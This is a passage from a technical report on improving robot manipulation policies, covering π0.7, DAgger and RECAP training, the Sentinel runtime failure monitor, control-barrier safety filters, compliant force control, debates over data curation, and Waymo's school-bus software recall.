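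A new model can make better use of the same recordings, as the one with a pretrained image network did in the scaling study. It can also use information that an older design ignored. *π0.7*, for example, receives the current image and up to six past images from each camera, spaced one second apart. On tasks that require memory, it matched or outperformed earlier models that the company had fine-tuned for those tasks. A policy with this design could in principle keep track of a hand that has just disappeared behind a pan.

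The researchers also tested whether the model could ignore a pattern in its training data. In the demonstrations, rubbish always went in the bin and dishes in a tub, so they asked the model to do the reverse. It did much better than its two predecessors, π0.5 and π0.6. For another reversed task, moving food from the microwave to the fridge, it needed a second model that generated pictures of the intended result. The three VLAs differed in training data as well as design, so the test doesn't show how much of the gain came from the design.

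Whatever its design, a model can't learn to stop for a hand if nothing in its training shows or rewards stopping. Besides computing time for training, a new model requires the developer to repeat every safety test, because it may fail where the old one didn't.

### Corrections and the robot's own experience

Ordinary demonstrations rarely show how to recover from the policy's own mistakes. DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is a method that Ross and colleagues introduced in 2010 to collect this missing information:

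1. Train a policy on the demonstrations.
2. Run the policy and record the states it reaches.
3. Have an expert give the right action for each of those states.
4. Add the new pairs to the dataset, retrain on everything and repeat.

If the arm drifts three centimetres to the left of the dish rack, the new data collected in DAgger pair that position with a movement back to the right. People find it hard to specify the correct joint angles for a recorded image, so a common version, human-gated DAgger, uses the live takeovers described earlier.

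Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, combined such corrections with reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves through rewards for its own attempts. Their method, RECAP, starts with a VLA that has already learned from demonstrations. The robot attempts the task, and people label each attempt as a success or a failure. A second network then learns to predict how many steps remain until success. The researchers use its predictions to calculate the advantage of each stretch of movement:

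$$A=\sum_{t'=t}^{t+N-1} r_{t'}+V(o_{t+N})-V(o_t)$$

Here $o_t$ is what the robot observes at step $t$, $V$ is minus the predicted number of remaining steps, and the reward $r$ is −1 for each step taken. Suppose the network predicts that 100 steps remain, and ten steps later it predicts 80. Then $A$ is −10 − 80 + 100 = 10, so the robot is ten steps ahead of the prediction. If the robot fumbles instead and the prediction is still 100, $A$ is −10.

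The policy trains on both good and bad movements, each labeled with a line of text stating whether its advantage was above a threshold for the task. During deployment, the policy always receives the line for a high advantage. A failed grasp can therefore stay in the dataset as an example of what to avoid, whereas a curation filter would delete it.

On folding varied laundry and making espresso, adding data from the robot's own runs more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. Success rates were above 90 per cent on every task except the varied laundry. The researchers also tried to remove one known fault. When a T-shirt was laid flat in a particular position, the starting policy often folded it with the collar facing the wrong way. After two rounds of 600 attempts, with no human corrections, the policy succeeded 97 per cent of the time.

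The training method mattered as well as the data. Amin and colleagues applied two other reinforcement-learning methods to the same laundry data, and both produced far fewer successes per hour than RECAP. Both methods also had trouble improving on the policy from before the new runs. Physical Intelligence, which developed RECAP, ran the comparison itself.

RECAP needs a lot of robot time. For cardboard box assembly, each round used 600 unaided attempts and 360 with human help. If every attempt had run to the ten-minute limit, one round would have taken 160 robot-hours. Boxes assembled per hour fell after the first round and doubled only after the second. People also had to label the outcomes and reset the scene between attempts.

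The researchers point out that taking over from the robot disrupts a run, that even experts intervene inconsistently, and that corrections do little for subtler qualities such as speed. Yet RECAP labels every human correction as a good movement, including clumsy ones. An auditor should therefore check corrections and success labels as carefully as the original demonstrations.

RECAP's reward counts only time and success, so unless testers label hasty runs as failures, it could penalize a robot for waiting when that is safer. Ranking demonstrations by task success could do the same. The researchers didn't test whether the trained policies became less careful.

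### Detecting failures as they happen

A runtime monitor observes a policy as it runs and raises an alarm when the policy seems to be failing. Agia describes one called Sentinel, which checks for both erratic movement and lack of progress.

The check for erratic movement, STAC, uses the fact that many policies plan further ahead than they act. Suppose a policy plans 16 steps, executes eight and then plans again. Steps 9 to 16 appear in both plans. Each time, STAC samples many possible plans and measures how far the old and new sets differ over the shared steps. It adds up the differences during the run:

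$$\eta_t=\sum_{i=0}^{j-1}\hat D\big(\bar\pi_{ik},\tilde\pi_{(i+1)k}\big)$$

where $k$ is the number of steps between plans, $j$ is the number of times the policy has replanned, $\bar\pi$ and $\tilde\pi$ are the old and new sets of plans for the shared steps, and $\hat D$ is the distance between them. Comparing whole sets prevents many false alarms. If a policy can carry a plate to either side of a jug, one sampled plan may go left and the next right even though the policy is working normally.

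Developers set STAC's alarm threshold using scores from successful runs. If the threshold is the 95th percentile of those scores, about 5 per cent of similar successful runs should cause a false alarm. This guarantee doesn't extend to unfamiliar conditions, and there is no equivalent guarantee that STAC will catch a failure.

STAC can miss a policy that consistently does the wrong thing, such as holding a plate in mid-air. Sentinel therefore also uses a vision-language model to check whether the robot is making progress, based on a video of the run so far, the task description and the time limit. On simulated tasks where most failures were of this kind, STAC alone caught 44 per cent of them and the combination caught 93 per cent, with a 7 per cent increase in false alarms.

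Agia also compared STAC with methods that detect unfamiliar camera images. When two simulated robots tried to close boxes of unfamiliar sizes, the image methods raised an alarm on every run, although 41 per cent of runs succeeded, so an unfamiliar scene is a poor sign of failure by itself. STAC caught 99 per cent of the failures and raised no alarm on 93 per cent of the successes.

In a test on a real robot that pushed a chair, Sentinel flagged all ten failed runs and one of the ten successful ones. With so few runs, the true detection rate could be as low as 74 per cent, and the false alarm rate among successful runs could be as high as 39 per cent, each at 95 per cent confidence.

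A monitor takes fairly little work to set up. The chair test needed only ten successful runs for calibration, plus computing power to sample extra plans. But Sentinel detects failures as they occur, which may be too late to save a falling plate. The vision-language model, GPT-4o, took 14 seconds on average to respond, which is much too slow to protect a hand, though newer models may be faster. The robot also needs a safe response to an alarm. Freezing is reasonable when the robot is holding a plate over the counter, but dangerous if the arm is already pressing on someone's fingers.

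### Safety limits outside the policy

A safety filter is a program that checks each action before it reaches the motors and changes or blocks any that would break a limit. It doesn't depend on how the policy chose the action, so it can enforce those limits on a badly trained or poisoned policy as well as on a good one.

One common design uses a control barrier function, $h$, which measures the remaining safety margin. The filter allows an action only if the margin shrinks by no more than a fixed share, $\gamma$, in the next step:

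$$h(x_{t+1})\ge(1-\gamma)\,h(x_t)$$

Suppose the arm must stay at least 10 centimetres from a hand, so $h$ is the distance minus 10, and $\gamma$ is 0.1. At a distance of 30 centimetres, $h$ is 20 and the arm may move 2 centimetres closer in one step, or 60 centimetres per second at 30 steps per second. At a distance of 15 centimetres, the limit falls to 15 centimetres per second. The arm slows as it approaches and never comes closer than 10 centimetres, as long as the hand keeps still, the sensors measure its position correctly and the motors follow the command.

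A real filter also has to allow for the hand's speed, sensor delays and the arm's stopping distance. If the filter and the policy share a camera, a hand behind a pan is invisible to both. A separate sensor costs more but avoids this shared weakness.

A safety filter that changes a robot's actions can't make the robot better at its task. It may lower the success rate, because each change can take the arm to a position that the training data don't cover. It also enforces only the limits that engineers have defined. A limit on distance from hands won't stop the arm from cracking a plate. Developers should therefore test the policy and filter together. To test the filter alone, they can run staged trials in which a program steers the arm towards a dummy hand.

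### Mechanical and control design

Some demonstrations are bad because of the robot the operator had to use. Under ordinary position control, an arm that meets an obstacle keeps pushing towards its target, whereas under compliant control, often called force control, it yields. The arm in the earlier example had a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre and pressed with 40 newtons when its target lay two centimetres beyond a surface. With a stiffness of 300 newtons per metre, it would press with 6 newtons.

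In *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*, experienced operators steered a robot through four tasks, making 30 attempts at each task in each control mode. The peak forces the paper reports come from representative recordings.

| Task | Success, position control | Success, force control | Peak force, position control | Peak force, force control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 100% | 100% | 11.2 N | 12.1 N |
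| Opening a door | 83.3% | 100% | 120.5 N | 34.6 N |
| Wiping a whiteboard | 80.0% | 100% | 94.4 N | 29.2 N |
| Carrying a box, left and right hands | 86.7% | 100% | 72.6 and 85.3 N | 32.7 and 25.7 N |

Force control reduced peak contact force by 55 to 71 per cent on the last three tasks but did not help with stacking. Over those three tasks, position control failed in 15 of 90 attempts and force control in none, a difference too large to be explained by chance. Maniformer estimates that 18.5 per cent of its collection hours involve tasks that clearly need compliance, and that another 38.7 per cent involve tasks that would benefit from it.

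Maniformer trained no policies on these recordings. But a compliant controller on the finished robot should reduce the force caused by a wrong position command, whatever data the policy learned from.

The robot's shape matters too. The same team calculated the reach of 25 two-armed robots from their computer models. In a vertical slice through the right shoulder, table-mounted arms could reach 91 per cent of positions and humanoid arms 55 per cent. Letting the shoulder move by 15 centimetres made the reachable area 3.4 to 5.5 times as large. A tool 10 centimetres longer also extended the reach but forced the joints closer to their limits. An arm that can reach the rack comfortably needs fewer detours, which the team's policies had copied almost in full. These calculations leave out collisions and the load's weight, so the real gains may be smaller.

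New hardware can't correct a wrong instruction in the training data or add a situation the data lacks. It can also make old recordings less useful, because the same command may produce a different movement on the new machine. Checking calibration before deployment is often the cheapest work on the robot itself.

### The levers side by side

| Lever | Faults it can fix | Faults it can't fix | Main cost | Recent measured effect |
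|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data audit and curation | Wrong labels, bad timing, harmful demonstrations | Faults in the deployed robot, missing sensors | Reviewers' time, retraining | CUPID raised success at pulling out a book from 44% to 84% |
| More data | Gaps in variety | Faults that the new episodes share | Operators and robots | Removing the most varied fifth hurt new tasks much more than removing a random fifth (*π0.7*) |
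| Different model or training method | Averaged actions, lack of memory, poor use of mixed data | Hazards absent from all training | Computing, repeated tests | RECAP far outperformed two other methods on the same data (Amin and colleagues) |
| Corrections and experience | The policy's own recurring mistakes, slowness | Hazards that never arise in the runs, wrong rewards | Hundreds of supervised attempts | Successes per hour more than doubled and failures roughly halved on two hard tasks (Amin and colleagues) |
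| Runtime monitor | Failures that would go unnoticed | Their causes, sudden harm | Calibration runs, a safe fallback | Flagged 10 of 10 failures and 1 of 10 successes (Agia) |
| Safety filter | Breaches of defined limits | Task failures, hazards without a limit or a sensor | Reliable sensing, slower work | Needs staged trials on the particular robot |
| Mechanical or control design | Excess force, poor reach, awkward movements | Wrong labels, missing situations | New parts, possible mismatch with old data | Peak contact force 55–71% lower during teleoperation (*Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*) |

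Readers can't rank the seven levers by the last column because it mixes success rates, successes per hour, alarms and newtons from different robots and tasks. None of these studies tests all seven levers on the same task. The levers also affect one another. *Physical AI* concludes that a robot's ability depends on how its components work together, and that researchers should therefore evaluate complete systems under stated conditions.

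Such experiments need many trials. To test whether cleaning the data helps one model by 10 percentage points more than another, a developer needs four versions, because each model must be trained on both the original and the cleaned data. Each version needs about twice the 290 trials required to detect a simple rise from 70 to 80 per cent, so the total is more than 2,000.

An auditor can often narrow the choice of fix without ranking the options. If the joint readings are wrong at a known pose, the robot needs recalibration. If a person can't tell from the recorded images what the robot should do next, the robot needs another camera, a model with memory or demonstrations that include looking around. If the arm starts well, drifts and never recovers, corrections are a sensible next step. Data cleaning is the better choice when the failures match something in the recordings, such as one operator's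 way of gripping plates.

### Whether large models need clean data

Some evidence suggests that developers should be strict about data quality. CUPID produced a better policy for a two-armed task from fewer than a third of the demonstrations. Other evidence suggests that a large model can learn from almost any data. *π0.7* trained on failed episodes, clumsy demonstrations and the test runs of older models, and leaving out those test runs made it worse at laundry, espresso and box building.

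The researchers made this data useful by describing its quality. During training, most episodes came with notes on their speed, their quality on a scale up to 5, and whether they contained a mistake. When the robot is running, its instructions specify a fast episode of quality 5 with no mistake. Removing the notes from training also made the model worse on the same tasks.

One experiment varied data quality and the training method together. The researchers graded demonstrations of folding T-shirts and shorts by quality and speed. They then trained eight models, using the best 30, 50 and 80 per cent of the demonstrations and the full set, each with and without the notes. Adding weaker demonstrations could make the model worse when it was trained without the notes, but performance with the notes kept rising up to the full dataset.

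This result partly supports both sides. Poor demonstrations harmed a large model trained in the usual way, so scale alone didn't protect it. But those demonstrations also contained useful information that a filter would have discarded. The notes depended on people grading the episodes, which is part of an auditor's work. The experiment covered only one task, and its larger datasets also contained worse data, so it can't separate the effects of quantity and quality.

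An auditor could try the same approach with near misses. If the arm passes too close to a hand in an episode, the developer could label the episode as a mistake and train on it with that label instead of deleting it. None of these studies tested this, and the finished policy would need staged trials to confirm that it doesn't copy the near miss.

The benefit of curation can also depend on the type of policy. In Bassi's test, filtering by jerk clearly helped only the diffusion policy. This is surprising because a diffusion policy can represent several strategies, so it can lose more when a filter removes one. A developer therefore can't predict a filter's effect from the policy's design alone.

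Some data faults seem to harm very different models, since CUPID's selections also improved the much larger π0. The task may matter as much as the model. Agia hypothesizes, based on a handful of tasks, that curation helps most with complex tasks that need precision, and that current policies may tolerate or even benefit from weaker demonstrations on easier ones.

### Waymo and school buses

It is also hard to tell which change made a robotaxi more reliable. In December 2025 Waymo filed a software recall with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration because its cars could drive past stopped school buses. By then, the school district in Austin, Texas, had reported further violations after Waymo said it had updated the software.

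A software recall shows that the company identified a safety defect and changed the software. It doesn't by itself show whether the company retrained a model on new examples of buses, added a driving rule or did both. To credit new data with an improvement, an auditor would need the dataset versions from before and after the change and a list of everything else that changed. The auditor would also need the number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus, because total violations could fall during the school holidays, when vehicles encounter fewer stopped school buses, even if the software had not improved.
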